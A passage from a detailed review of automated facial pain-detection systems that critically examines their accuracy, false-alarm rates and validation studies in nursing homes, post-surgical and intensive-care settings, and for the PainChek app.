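In the Regina sessions, a physiotherapist was deliberately looking for pain, and one frame in eight showed it. Pain would probably show on a resident's face much less often on an ordinary day, so even with the same AUC of 0.86, a larger share of the system's detections would be false alarms.

Suppose that a camera has a clear view of one resident's face for ten hours a day and the system scores one frame a minute, or 600 frames. Suppose also that pain shows in 12 of them (2%), that the AUC of 0.86 carries over unchanged, and that the model's scores for pain and no-pain frames follow two normal curves of equal width. The staff can then choose among cut-offs like these:

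| Share of painless frames passed over | Pain frames caught, of 12 | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 59 | 11% |
| 95% | 5 | 29 | 16% |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 6 | 30% |

At the 90% setting, 46% of the same model's alarms would be correct on the Regina footage and 11% on the ward. The strictest setting still produces about 290 false alarms a day in a home with 50 residents. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 24 hours of carer time a day. With the lower AUC of 0.787, the strictest setting would catch one or two of the 12 pain frames, with the same number of false alarms.

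Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. Pain usually lasts longer than one frame, so a system could wait for several consecutive high scores before alerting anyone, and in the dementia group the AUC improved with 20-second windows. Other assumptions are too optimistic. The painless Regina footage shows people lying in bed or moving with a physiotherapist, and includes few of the meals, conversations and yawns of a normal day. Closed eyes alone add 1 to PSPI, which puts a dozing resident halfway to the alarm level. The system also couldn't score residents while their faces were turned away, and it discarded 35% of the frames even in sessions with three cameras pointed at the face.

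The system might be more useful for tracking change than for raising alarms. In the example, the 90% setting flags about 66 frames on a normal day. If the resident developed a sore hip and pain showed in 60 frames instead of 12, it would flag about 90. No single flag would be trustworthy, but the rise of 24 is about three times the variation expected by chance if the frames are independent. Such a rise could prompt a nurse to assess the resident with an observational scale. This works only if the false alarm rate stays steady from day to day, and a new chair or a moved lamp might change it.

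### Tests outside the recordings

The first live test took place in a laboratory with people who did not have dementia. In *Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior*, Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues (2025) gave 65 older adults living in the community, with an average age of 71.8, three safe heat-pain tasks while the system scored their faces in real time, and compared its output with manual coding. The system did better when only stronger expressions counted as pain, and better for women than for men, although both had similar average pain scores.

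Results on SynPAIN's computer-generated faces had suggested the same gap between the sexes, but Rezaei's team had found only a small gap in the dementia group, with correlations of 0.50 for women and 0.46 for men. Neither the shoulder archive nor the Regina set records race or ethnicity, so the team could not check differences by race or ethnicity on real patients.

Stopyn and colleagues planned to refine the system before taking it into long-term care. Taati and colleagues report that an evaluation in four Saskatchewan nursing homes is under way. Unlike the Regina recordings, it should provide a count of false alarms per resident per day and some idea of how staff respond to alarms.

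Few other projects have got this far. Almost 76% of AI tools for assessing and managing pain in older adults are still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to the University of Auckland's *AI may miss the mark for older adults* (2026). *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a 2025 scoping review, found that most studies of signs of pain in people with dementia still rely on human observers.

A camera in a bedroom also raises questions of privacy and consent. People with dementia may forget or pull off a wearable sensor, which favours devices that nobody has to wear, but a camera also records roommates, visitors and staff. Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, reviewed 48 studies of monitoring technology and call for developers to address the privacy and consent of residents and carers from the start.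 Rezaei and colleagues plan to analyse the video on a small computer beside the camera and store none of it. That would keep the pictures private, but a resident with severe dementia still could not consent to the camera, so someone else would have to decide for them.

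## Patients after surgery and in intensive care

Hospital patients seem to be good candidates for automated pain assessment from video because they stay in bed, nurses already monitor them, and many are in pain. *Deep Learning-Based Pain Classifier Based on the Facial Expression* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that more than half of intensive-care patients have moderate to severe pain at rest and that 80% have pain during procedures.

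Most surgical patients can rate their own pain within hours of the operation, but many intensive-care patients need a nurse to score it for them. Self-reported scores, which are the best labels for training and testing an automated system, are therefore easiest to get from the patients who least need one.

### What a hospital bed does to the picture

A breathing tube and its tape cover much of the mouth, a feeding tube crosses the nose and upper lip, and an oxygen mask covers both the nose and mouth. These hide nose wrinkling, lip raising and mouth opening, leaving mainly the brows and eyes visible. Sedated patients also have their eyes closed most of the time, so eye closure, which adds a point to the PSPI score, does not indicate pain. Patients who have received a lot of fluid often have swollen faces, which makes the remaining movements weaker. Ward lighting is poor, and beds are not positioned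 for the camera.

Drugs are a harder problem because no camera can correct for their effects. Sedatives dull facial expression, and neuromuscular blockers remove it by paralysing the muscles but do not relieve pain. A program that reads facial movement would score a paralysed patient as pain-free even if they were in pain. Researchers usually exclude such patients.

### Children after appendix surgery

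*Automated assessment of children's postoperative pain using computer vision*, published by Karan Sikka and colleagues in 2015, describes an early hospital test. The team filmed 50 patients aged 5 to 18 after keyhole surgery to remove the appendix and asked them to rate their own pain. Software scored the action units, and a model trained on those scores separated pain from no pain with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.94. According to the university announcement by Ward, team member Marian Bartlett had co-founded Emotient, a company that sold facial expression software.

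The team filmed each child within 24 hours of surgery, on the next day, and two to four weeks later, according to Pain News Network's *New Software Helps Doctors See Kids' Pain Levels*. Xu, Craig and colleagues repeated the work with 143 children in *Automated Pain Detection in Facial Videos of Children using Human-Assisted Transfer Learning*. At each visit, someone pressed on the surgical site for ten seconds while a camera ran, and the child rated the pain. A rating of 4 or more counted as pain. The children lay in a hospital bed for the first two visits and sat in a reclining chair in an outpatient laboratory for the last. The study found that this schedule creates a problem, because the setting changes along with the time since surgery.

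All 324 pain clips were filmed in the hospital bed, while 235 of the 430 painless clips were filmed in the chair. A model could therefore classify many clips correctly by distinguishing the bed from the chair.

The AUC was 0.77 on all clips together. On hospital clips alone, the comparison a ward would need, it was 0.61 to 0.63 for models trained on both painful and painless hospital clips. A model trained only on painful bed clips and painless chair clips did best at telling those two apart and worst on the hospital comparison. The hospital comparison is harder partly because children there who rated their pain 1 to 3 counted as painless, while nearly all children rated it 0 at the last visit. But a trained FACS coder's scores gave similar results in both settings, which suggests that the software also contributes to the gap. Its score for raised cheeks barely matched the coder's, which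 corresponded better to the software's score for raised lip corners.

Xu and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the coder's scores from the software's. On 70 children whose data had not been used to train either network, this raised the hospital AUC from 0.69 to 0.72. That gain is smaller than the difference between the two groups of children, since the software's original scores gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.63 on the first group. Sikka's team had followed the same filming schedule, so the chair probably raised its AUC of 0.84 to 0.94 somewhat too.

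The review *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment* reports that a 2022 system for children after surgery, which combined video with skin conductance, reached 90.91% accuracy, 100% sensitivity and 81.82% specificity. The sample may have been tiny, because a system that correctly classified all 11 painful recordings and 9 of 11 painless ones would get the same percentages.

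### Adults who can give a number

*Artificial intelligence to evaluate postoperative pain based on facial expression recognition* (2022), from Nice, is the largest of these studies. Fontaine and colleagues trained a convolutional network on pictures of patients taken before and after surgery. They had 2,810 images of 1,189 patients, labelled with the patient's own pain rating from 0 to 10. They tested the network on a separate external set of 120 images and asked 33 nurses to judge pain from the face in the same situation.

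| | Network | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the patient's rating | 53% | 14.9% |
| Catches pain rated 4 or more | 89.7% | 44.9% |
| Catches pain rated 7 or more | 77.5% | 17.0% |

The network's average error was 2.4 points, which is strange given that it rated 53% of the images exactly right. If that average covers all 120 images, the 47% it got wrong were off by about five points on average, so few were near matches. For comparison, always answering 5 would give an average error of 2.7 if the ratings were evenly spread. If the 2.4 covers only the wrong answers, the overall average error is about 1.1, which is a much better result.

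The nurses' sensitivities are consistent with long-standing evidence that observers underestimate pain, although a nurse at the bedside has much more information than the patient's face alone. The comparison is also incomplete because the paper's abstract reports these sensitivities without the specificities.

The study enrolled only adults who could rate their pain as a number, according to *Acute Pain Assessment Using Facial Expression Analysis*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of its registry entry. It excluded anyone with a dressing, wound or swelling on the face. Fontaine's team suggests using the network especially for people who can't report their pain properly, but the study included none of them.

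Timothy Heintz and colleagues at UC San Diego used three cameras to film 77 people before, during and after surgery, according to HealthDay's *ASA* (2023), a report from an anaesthesiology conference. Their models were 88% accurate against the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT), a bedside scale, and 66% accurate against the patients' own ratings. Physician's Weekly adds that the team drew 143,293 images from 274 pain episodes in 69 patients and divided the images at random. That is more than 500 images per episode, so test images almost certainly had near-duplicates in the training set. This should have inflated both figures, so accuracy against self-report was probably below even 66%.

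*Machine learning model of facial expression outperforms models using analgesia nociception index* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) used 155 recordings made after stomach surgery. Its facial model predicted patients' pain ratings better than vital signs did, and better than an index that some monitors calculate from the heart rhythm. In the volunteers exposed to heat, body signals had predicted pain better than the face did. The result may have reversed here because surgery, blood loss and drugs all disturb the pulse and blood pressure. In *Application of deep learning-based facial pain recognition model for postoperative pain assessment* (2025), a model reached an AUC of 0.90 for severe pain. The data included 503 patients, but also 51 volunteers pretending to be in pain, whose expressions probably differ from those of people in real pain.

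### Intensive care

Each of the three intensive-care teams took its labels from a bedside scale.

Wu and colleagues filmed 341 patients in Taichung, Taiwan, and used the facial item of CPOT, which nurses score 0 for a relaxed face, 1 for a tense one and 2 for a grimace. They cropped each picture to the area between the hairline and the nose to avoid tubes and masks, and dropped faces turned more than 30 degrees. The network compared each face with a relaxed picture of the same patient, much as the Toronto and Regina system does. This required examples of all three scores from each patient, which left 63 patients and 746 clips of 20 seconds.

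With video, the network told a relaxed face from a tense or grimacing one about 81% of the time, and a relaxed face from a grimace about 88% of the time. It chose correctly among all three grades about 60% of the time, while always answering "relaxed" would have been right 47% of the time. Grimaces made up 5% of all the videos the nurses recorded, but selecting the 63 patients raised that share to 19% in the analysis, so a ward would see more false alarms for each real one than the analysis did.

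The test patients may not have been new to the network. Wu and colleagues divided their data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets without stating that they kept each patient in one set. The nurses recorded three clips at each observation, so a random split of clips would put footage from the same minute and a half in both the training and test sets. To imitate a new patient, the team also ran the network without the relaxed reference picture, and accuracy hardly fell. But the network could still have been trained on other clips of the same patient.

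Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, handled this point better. They filmed 61 patients in a Beijing intensive-care unit for a minute at a time and always tested the model on patients who were not in its training data. The label was the full CPOT score, on which a nurse and a doctor agreed closely. A transformer using action units was 84.7% accurate at separating severe pain from none and 70.6% accurate at separating mild pain from none. Always answering "no pain" would have been about 56% accurate on either task. They defined severe pain as a CPOT score of 3 or more out of 8, a range that Heintz's group had simply called pain.

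Cui and colleagues also selected the six most useful action units, including lowered brows, raised brows, tightened eyelids and parted lips. Removing brow lowering alone cut the accuracy on severe pain to 75.6%. They chose the six using results from all the patients, including those in the test sets, so the 84.7% is probably a little high. The standard PSPI units, which required no selection, reached 81.3%.

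The team excluded the most difficult intensive-care cases, including people who were deeply sedated or delirious, had dementia or wore facial dressings, and no patient had a breathing tube. It also kept the lighting constant and asked patients to look at the camera. Cui and colleagues cite a network by Yuan and others that uses action units to guide the reading of partly hidden faces.

### The NEVVA pilot

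The patients in a French pilot most closely resembled the people the technology is meant for. *Calibration trial of an innovative medical device (NEVVA©)* (Bellal, Lelandais et al., 2024) enrolled 30 adults in Caen, all on ventilators and under deep sedation at the start. An iPhone above the bed tracked a mesh of 1,220 points on the face about 20 times a second, for two eight-hour periods a day over three days. Nurses scored the Behavioral Pain Scale every hour. The label came from the scale's facial item, which runs from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 counted as pain.

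Most of the data were unusable:

| Hourly scores | Number |
|---|---|
| Planned | 1,440 |
| Obtained | 1,006 |
| With any facial data in the surrounding 20 minutes | 637 |
| With at least 10 minutes of facial data | 130 |

Because the phone was often in the wrong place or the room too dark, the device could assess only 13% of the moments that a nurse had assessed. The team has since started a second stage, in which an app checks that the phone is tracking the face before the nurse enters a score.

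Of the 130 remaining scores, 22 showed pain. Bellal and colleagues tried many kinds of model with features from the brows, eyes, nose and lip, and the best one used only the brows. It measured how far and for how long the brow points moved away from their average position over the 20 minutes, then gave each recording the label of the most similar recordings from other patients. When tested on patients who were new to the model, it had an AUC of 0.79. At the chosen cut-off, its sensitivity was 81.8% and its specificity 72.2%, corresponding to 18 of 22 painful recordings detected and 30 of 108 painless ones wrongly flagged.

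Both figures are rough. The sensitivity is based on 22 painful recordings, so its true value could plausibly be from about 61% to 93%. The team also chose the model, its settings and the cut-off based on their performance on these same recordings, so scores would probably be lower for new patients.

Seven of the 30 patients were awake and communicating on the second day, and 15 on the third. Their own pain ratings would have been a useful check on the nurses' assessments, especially as Bellal and colleagues cite a finding that 55% of intensive-care nurses underestimate patients' pain.

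### How many alarms would be false

If the NEVVA model checked a patient 1,000 times and the patient was in pain during 200 of those checks, it would detect pain in 164 of the 200 (81.8%). It would also flag 222 of the 800 painless checks (27.8%), so 58% of its 386 alarms would be false. Pain in one check out of five is realistic, because nurses in Caen saw pain in 112 of the 637 scores with any facial data (18%). The other rows show how much the share of false alarms depends on how common pain is.

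| Share of checks with pain | Alarms per 1,000 checks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Painful checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 305 | 264 | 87% | 9 |
| 1 in 5 | 386 | 222 | 58% | 36 |
| 1 in 2 | 548 | 139 | 25% | 91 |

A ten-bed unit with hourly checks would have about 93 alarms a day at the middle rate, 53 of them false. That is a lot of alarms, but nurses who did a full assessment only after an alarm would do 93 a day, compared with 240 if they assessed every patient every hour. They would miss pain in about 9 of 48 painful checks. Such a model might be useful for deciding which patients to assess next.

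If staff gave pain relief based on an alarm alone, more than half of the extra doses would go to patients whom a nurse would have scored as pain-free. Bellal and colleagues warn that too much sedation and pain relief can slow breathing and harm the kidneys and gut. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* reports that Gomutbutra and colleagues, in a Thai study of OpenFace, advised against using automated pain grades to set opioid doses because the software misjudged moderate pain more often than mild or severe pain.

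A false alarm here is one raised when the nurse saw no pain, so some of these alarms could reflect real pain. The errors would probably also be concentrated in certain patients. A patient who frowns in confusion or struggles against the tube could set off an alarm every hour, while one whose face is too swollen to move would never set one off.

### Projects in 2026

Newer projects are moving towards live use. Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, tried a real-time system on 50 patients in a recovery room in Babol, Iran. It tracks action units, runs a general emotion-recognition program alongside, and calibrates to each person's baseline. As with the Toronto and Regina system, a baseline recorded while the patient is already in pain would hide some of that pain, a particular risk after surgery. Dabbagh and Madadi (2026) argue in a comment on the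 study that agreement with existing pain scales is not enough to judge such a system, and that clinicians also need to know what its output means.

*Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) describes software that Cori Espelien is developing at the University of Virginia to measure small muscle movements in the face. She hopes it will help infants, people with dementia and intubated patients, but she is still improving its accuracy and it has yet to be tested in clinical settings. In Singapore, a trial that began in 2019 has been using phones to record the faces and posture of surgical patients. It has 370 participants and is due to finish in December 2026, according to BiotechHunter's *Pain Detection Through Automated Video Analysis*.

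*ReMiX-MAE* pretrains a masked autoencoder on matched colour, thermal and depth video so that the model can later work from an ordinary camera. It tests the model on 72 one-minute clips of 36 people with chronic pain, filmed at a pain clinic before and after injections. One patient's pain ratings fell from 9 to 1 during treatment, although their face changed only subtly. The paper also cites earlier findings that models trained on laboratory pain do much worse on clinical video. All 36 patients could rate their own pain, and none was in intensive care.

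The three intensive-care studies each took place in a single hospital and analysed recordings without using the results in care. Nobody has shown that a facial alarm in intensive care leads to better pain relief, lower drug doses or fewer days on a ventilator. Nobody has done the more basic test of filming patients who have a breathing tube but are awake enough to point to a number to rate their pain. Comparing the visible part of their faces with their own ratings would show whether the brows alone show enough to assess pain, before anyone relies on them for patients who can't point.

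## PainChek, the phone app used in nursing homes

Carers use PainChek with nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The carer who runs an assessment supplies most of the score. Mustafa Atee, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeffery Hughes developed the app at Curtin University in Perth as the electronic Pain Assessment Tool (ePAT), and PainChek Ltd now sells it.

### How the app reaches a score

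Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018), in *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*, describe an assessment that takes a minute or less.

1. The carer points a phone or tablet at the resident's face for three seconds. Software looks for nine action units and gives one point for each one it finds.
2. The carer goes through five checklists and answers yes or no to 33 signs, each worth one point.
3. The app adds up the points and converts the total into a level: no pain (0 to 6), mild (7 to 11), moderate (12 to 15) or severe (16 to 42).

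| Domain | Items | Scored by | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 9 | Software | Lowered brows, tightened eyelids, parted lips |
| Voice | 9 | Carer | Groaning, crying, repeated requests for help |
| Movement | 7 | Carer | Restlessness, guarding part of the body, pacing |
| Behaviour | 7 | Carer | Aggression, confusion, fear of being touched |
| Activity | 4 | Carer | Resisting care, altered sleep |
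| Body | 6 | Carer | Sweating, rapid breathing, painful conditions |

The software therefore contributes at most 9 of the 42 points, or 21%. If it detected all nine facial actions and the carer ticked nothing, the total would indicate only "mild pain". The carer's ticks alone can bring the total to "severe".

The nine facial items are AU4, AU6, AU7, AU9, AU10, AU12, AU20, AU25 and AU43. PainChek counts AU6, AU7, AU9 and AU10 separately, whereas PSPI counts only the stronger of AU6 and AU7 and the stronger of AU9 and AU10. PainChek also counts raised lip corners (AU12), so a resident laughing with an open mouth could score three points, for raised cheeks, raised lip corners and parted lips.

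Atee and colleagues chose yes-or-no items because carers find it hard to say whether a behaviour is mild, moderate or severe. As a result, a quiet groan and a loud one both score 1. Several items also describe the resident's general condition more than the present moment. A woman with arthritis who is usually confused and often resists being washed may score 3 on a day when nothing hurts. If she then lowers her brows, tightens her eyelids and parts her lips, her total is 6, which still means no pain. A single moan would raise it to 7, which means mild pain.

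Atee and colleagues set the boundaries between PainChek's pain levels by comparing its totals with Abbey Pain Scale categories in their first study, so "moderate" on the app means roughly what an Abbey rater would call moderate. On the Abbey scale, a carer gives a score from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe) for each of vocalisation, facial expression, body language, and behavioural, physiological and physical changes. A total of 0 to 2 out of 18 means no pain, 3 to 7 mild, 8 to 13 moderate and 14 or more severe.

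### The early validations

Two Australian studies and one in a British care home then tested how well the two scales agree. A later study took place on hospital wards.

| Study | People | Paired ratings | Correlation with Abbey | Authors tied to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, first | 40 | 353 | 0.882 | Atee, Hoti, Hughes |
| Australia, second | 34 | 400 | 0.911 | Atee, Hoti, Hughes |
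| UK care home | 22 | 302 | 0.818 | Hoti, Hughes |
| London hospitals | 63 | 60 (at rest) | 0.762 | None |

By 2018, Atee, Hoti and Hughes all held shares in PainChek Ltd and had a patent application under examination. Hughes was the company's chief scientific officer, Hoti a consultant and Atee a research scientist. Brett and Severn reviewed the app in 2023 for the Canadian health technology agency CADTH and found that every study then available was either funded by the company or run by people within it. The studies' samples were small and 90% to 100% white.

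The correlation is lower in studies with weaker ties to the developers, but this may reflect differences in participants' scores rather than the developers' involvement. Residents in the second Australian study averaged 8.3 points at rest, against 5.9 in the UK home and 3.6 in the London hospitals. Higher scores usually come with a wider spread, which raises correlations.

The developers also reanalysed the second Australian study to check the cut-off score between pain and no pain. With a cut-off of 7, the app identified 96.1% of the ratings that the Abbey scale classed as pain and 91.4% of those it classed as no pain. These are the highest figures reported for PainChek in adults.

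Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) ran the British study in a single home (*Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*). A researcher using the app and a nurse using the Abbey scale rated residents at the same time, without seeing each other's scores. They did this at rest and again just after movement, such as standing up. Kappa for the four pain categories was 0.64 at rest and 0.84 after movement.

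The same two people made all 302 pairs of ratings, so the results depend on the raters as much as on the scales. The nurse had worked in the home for six years, and the researcher had spent four months visiting it. These conditions are fairly close to those in a home with settled staff, but not to those in a home with many new staff. Only 22 people were rated, with an average of nearly 14 pairs of ratings each.

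### Patients in hospital

*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) is the most independent test, because none of the three researchers works for the company. They recruited 63 people with dementia on six wards in two London hospitals and added the PAINAD scale as a second reference. Of the participants, 64% were white British and 23% were Black.

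PainChek's correlation with PAINAD was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. The correlation at rest is low, especially since the researcher who filled in PAINAD and the Abbey scale also completed a PainChek assessment of the same patient, which could have made the scores more alike.

The three scales also gave different estimates of how many patients were in pain. At rest, PAINAD classified 40% of patients as in pain and the Abbey scale 43%, but only 14% of PainChek ratings reached its threshold of 7. PainChek may have missed pain, or the other two scales may have counted discomfort with another cause. There were no ratings from the patients themselves to settle the question, though 39% of the group had only mild or very mild dementia and some of them could perhaps have rated their own pain.

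Two researchers using the app on the same patient at rest agreed on the pain category 78% of the time. High agreement was likely even by chance, because 86% of all resting ratings were "no pain". Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. Sampson and colleagues also report a Gwet's coefficient of 0.76, a measure less affected by such uneven ratings. After movement, when pain was more common, kappa rose to 0.42.

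Six of the app's items, such as altered sleep or routines, require a week's knowledge of the person, which ward staff often lack. Leaving those items out raised the ICC between the two researchers from 0.69 to 0.78 at rest. The correlation with the Abbey scale barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.75.

### The US trial

A contractor, Donawa Lifescience, managed the company's largest validation study in five American nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York. The study supported the decision by the US regulator, the FDA (2025), to authorise PainChek Adult as an aid to clinical judgement.

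The trial enrolled 104 residents with moderate-to-severe dementia who could not reliably report pain, and analysed 103. They were 64 to 107 years old, 29% were men, 54% were White and 29% Black, and 95% had chronic pain (Burack, Mak and colleagues, 2025, *It only hurts when I move*). Residents who could not show facial expressions were not eligible.

Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, one with PainChek and one with the Abbey scale, once a week for up to ten weeks. They assessed residents at rest and after everyday movement, in random order. Neither rater knew the other's score, the resident's earlier scores or the coordinator's notes on the resident's condition. But both could see when a resident had just moved, and expecting movement to hurt could have led both to give higher scores.

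The main result was the agreement rate, which is the share of assessments the Abbey rater put in a category that PainChek put in the same one. The trial calculated it with a method that allows for repeated assessments of the same person. The first four columns below come from PainChek's US labelling. The last column comes from *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) and instead gives the share of assessments PainChek put in a category that the Abbey rater put in the same one.

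| Category | Agreement (95% interval) | Target set in advance | Result | Abbey agrees with PainChek's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% (88.7–96.8) | Lower limit above 85% | Met | 75.5% |
| Mild | 69.1% (62.0–76.1) | Lower limit above 73% | Missed | 89% |
| Moderate | 75% (65.4–86.8) | Estimate above 73% | Met | 82.8% |
| Severe | 83.3% (66.7–100) | Estimate above 73% | Met | 38.3% |

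The test was stricter for no pain and mild pain, where the whole interval had to exceed the target, than for moderate and severe pain, where only the estimate had to. Under the rule used for mild pain, moderate and severe pain would both have failed, since the lower limits of their intervals are 65.4% and 66.7%. Mild pain would have missed its target under either rule. An easier rule for rare categories is defensible, because a trial of this size could hardly have produced a narrow interval for them.

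Very few residents were in severe pain. The estimate of 83.3% is five in six and the lower limit is four in six, so the group could have been as small as six people. According to the labelling, the app's ability to assess severe pain is uncertain.

The last column matters more to a nurse, who has to decide how to act on the app's result. When PainChek reported severe pain, the Abbey rater agreed only 38.3% of the time. Mak and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of severe pain, and a hypothetical example supports their explanation. Suppose the Abbey rater finds severe pain 12 times and moderate pain 100 times. If the app rates 10 of the 12 severe cases and 16 of the moderate cases as severe, it reports severe pain 26 times and is right 10 times, or 38%. Rarity explains the low figure but doesn't make a "severe" result more trustworthy, so a nurse would do well to reassess the patient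 before giving a strong drug because of it.

PainChek may miss pain more often than it reports pain that the Abbey rater did not see. When the app reported no pain, the Abbey rater saw some pain about a quarter of the time. Together with the low agreement on mild pain, this suggests that the app often reported no pain in residents whom the Abbey rater scored just above the cutoff for pain. The London hospital figures also lean toward missed pain.

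### How often the app repeats itself

Test-retest reliability measures how closely a second assessment of the same resident matches the first. PainChek had an ICC of 0.73 (interval 0.62 to 0.81), and the Abbey scale had 0.59 (0.44 to 0.71). The intervals overlap, so PainChek is probably more consistent, but by how much is unclear. The second Australian study had reported 0.904.

The category, which is what staff act on, was the same both times in only 66.7% of cases. Of the residents whom the app first put in each category, it repeated the result for these shares:

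- no pain: 82%
- mild: 56%
- moderate: 52.9%
- severe: 25%

The ICC and the category figure can differ this much because a change from 6 to 7 points hardly affects an ICC but moves the resident from no pain to mild pain. Based on the rounded rates in the labelling, chance alone would have matched about 40% of the categories, which puts kappa near 0.45. Some of the changes may have been real, since pain comes and goes, but a single assessment would still be a poor guide to a resident's usual pain.

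### The announcement and the labelling

PainChek's announcement of the US authorisation summarises the trial for the public and care providers. The product's labelling covers the same data.

| Subject | Announcement | US labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Abbey scale | "Strong agreement" | Strong agreement, but the mild target was missed and severe pain is uncertain |
| Categories | "Accurate" | Uncertain in all categories, most of all moderate and severe |
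| Repeatability | "Superior" | ICC 0.73 against 0.59; same category 66.7% of the time |
| Different groups of residents | Consistent across age, gender, race and ethnicity | The same, with a note that participants were less diverse than the US population |

The announcement does not mention that the app missed one of its four main targets, though nothing in it is plainly false. The labelling is more open, but it gives the more favourable result first. It reports agreement above 70% in every category, counting each assessment separately, and then gives the 69.1% for mild pain.

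The labelling also presents plots of the difference between the two scales as support for the app's accuracy. The plots use z-scores, which express each result as a distance from its own scale's average. This makes a 42-point scale comparable with an 18-point one, but it also removes any general tendency for one scale to give higher scores than the other. The plots therefore cannot show whether PainChek underrates pain.

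### Testing against an unreliable reference

All of these results depend on the Abbey scale, whose reliability is moderate. *Pain assessment for people with dementia*, a 2014 review of earlier reviews, gives an ICC of 0.657 when the same rater uses it twice, close to the 0.59 in the US trial. Babicova and colleagues write that the 2018 UK guidelines recommend the Abbey scale or PAINAD, but Brett and Severn write that the same guidelines note the Abbey scale's wide use without recommending it.

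An imperfect reference can make a good tool look worse than it is. If the Abbey rater puts 100 assessments in the mild category but the resident is actually in mild pain in only 70 of them, a perfect app would match the rater 70 times and fail the trial's target. According to the labelling, the Abbey scale's limited reliability may have lowered the confidence limits in this way.

The same imperfection can also make a tool look more accurate than it is, if the tool makes the same mistakes. An app that also called the other 30 mild would agree 100 times out of 100. This could well happen here because both scales rely on someone watching for moans, grimaces and restlessness. A resident who lies still and quiet in pain would probably score low on both. Sampson and colleagues expected PainChek and the Abbey scale to agree well because the two are based on similar ideas.

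There is a standard formula for the effect of random error on a correlation. If two scales measure exactly the same thing and their errors are unrelated, the highest correlation to expect is

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

With the trial's retest figures this is √(0.73 × 0.59), or 0.66. The correlations in the earlier studies were well above that, at 0.76 to 0.91, most likely because the paired raters watched the same resident at the same moment, while a retest also picks up whatever changed in between. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that two people watching together will score alike, but weaker evidence that either score reflects how much pain the resident usually has. They provide no evidence about pain that doesn't show.

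A better reference standard is hard to find for people who cannot report pain. Researchers could test the app on people with milder dementia who can still report it, or give pain relief and check whether the score falls. A fall would at least show that the app responds to treatment.

### What the camera adds

The published trial results cover the 42-item total but not the face separately. A carer scoring the other 33 items on paper might have agreed with the Abbey scale nearly as well. In the London study, dropping six items hardly changed the correlation, which is slight evidence for this. A face scan that was often wrong could also go unnoticed in the total. Recalculating the agreement without the nine facial points, and then with nine points from a trained FACS coder, would test this. PainChek already has the data for the first calculation.

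Some evidence covers the face items alone, but it is hard to interpret. Brett and Severn describe an Australian study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total scores than other residents, while the automated face scores showed no difference. They suggest that carers' biases, or a lack of culturally specific training, may have affected the manual items. If so, that favours automated scoring of the face. But the face contributes only nine points, so a difference would also be harder to detect there. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* looked at which facial actions appeared at which pain levels in routine assessments. Those levels came from the app's total score, which includes the facial actions, so some link was inevitable.

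PainChek's *Introduction* to the US version rules out facial analysis for people whose expression is impaired, for example by stroke or Parkinson's disease, and for those with severe depression, anxiety disorders or schizophrenia. Residents must also be awake, and the scan can fail if the light is poor or the resident moves too much or becomes agitated. Because the app counts restlessness and distress as signs of pain, some of the residents who most need an assessment will be the hardest to scan.

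If PainChek repeatedly fails to score the face, the American version of its *Warnings and Cautions* tells staff to switch to another observational scale or try again later. The Australian version allows the carer to score the face by hand, so Australian totals may include some facial scores that the software did not produce.

### Use in nursing homes

Staff have taken up the app on a large scale. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* (Hoti, Vahia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 residents, about 24 per resident, made between February 2018 and June 2023. Nearly 15,000 staff at 434 care providers carried them out, 93% of them in Australia. Just over half of the residents scored above 6 at least once.

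Using data supplied by PainChek Ltd, Hoti and colleagues found that residents whom staff had marked as distressed had 12 times the odds of moderate or severe pain. But "distressed" is one of the app's 42 items, so ticking it raises the pain score directly. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap may inflate the results. The size of the dataset does not solve the problem, because none of its two million assessments includes a separate measure of pain.

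Staff who use the app mostly like it. According to TSA's *Scottish care professionals report positive perceptions of PainChek® for dementia pain assessment* (2026), researchers at Edinburgh Napier University surveyed care home staff with experience of the app. Of the respondents, 82.1% thought it effective, 75% said it helped them make decisions about pain, and 92.8% found the layout efficient. The percentages suggest that about 28 people responded, and the survey probably left out staff who had stopped using the app. In a smaller Australian interview study that Brett and Severn cite, carers and families also found it helpful, but some worried about privacy and about inexperienced staff using it.

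The clearest sign that the app changes what staff do also comes from Scotland. The Care Inspectorate, the national regulator of care services, tried it in 21 care settings. The company says that inspectors had found no documented baseline pain assessments in any of them beforehand, and that staff then completed over 10,000 in six months. That is about 18 a week in each setting, which is a real change however accurate the scores were, but a paper scale introduced with the same training and attention might have done as much.

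### Whether residents were better off

More assessments help residents only if someone treats the pain. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek®* noted in 2021 that no study had examined PainChek's effect on clinical outcomes, and Brett and Severn still found none in 2023.

*Clinical impact of a multifaceted intervention aimed at decreasing distress in people living with dementia* describes Reconnect, an Australian programme that began in April 2020 and introduced PainChek around January 2021. Staff shared the scores with the mental health team that reviewed each person's medication. On average, 21.7% of people were on regular pain relief in the programme's first six months, compared with 48.1% in the same months a year later.

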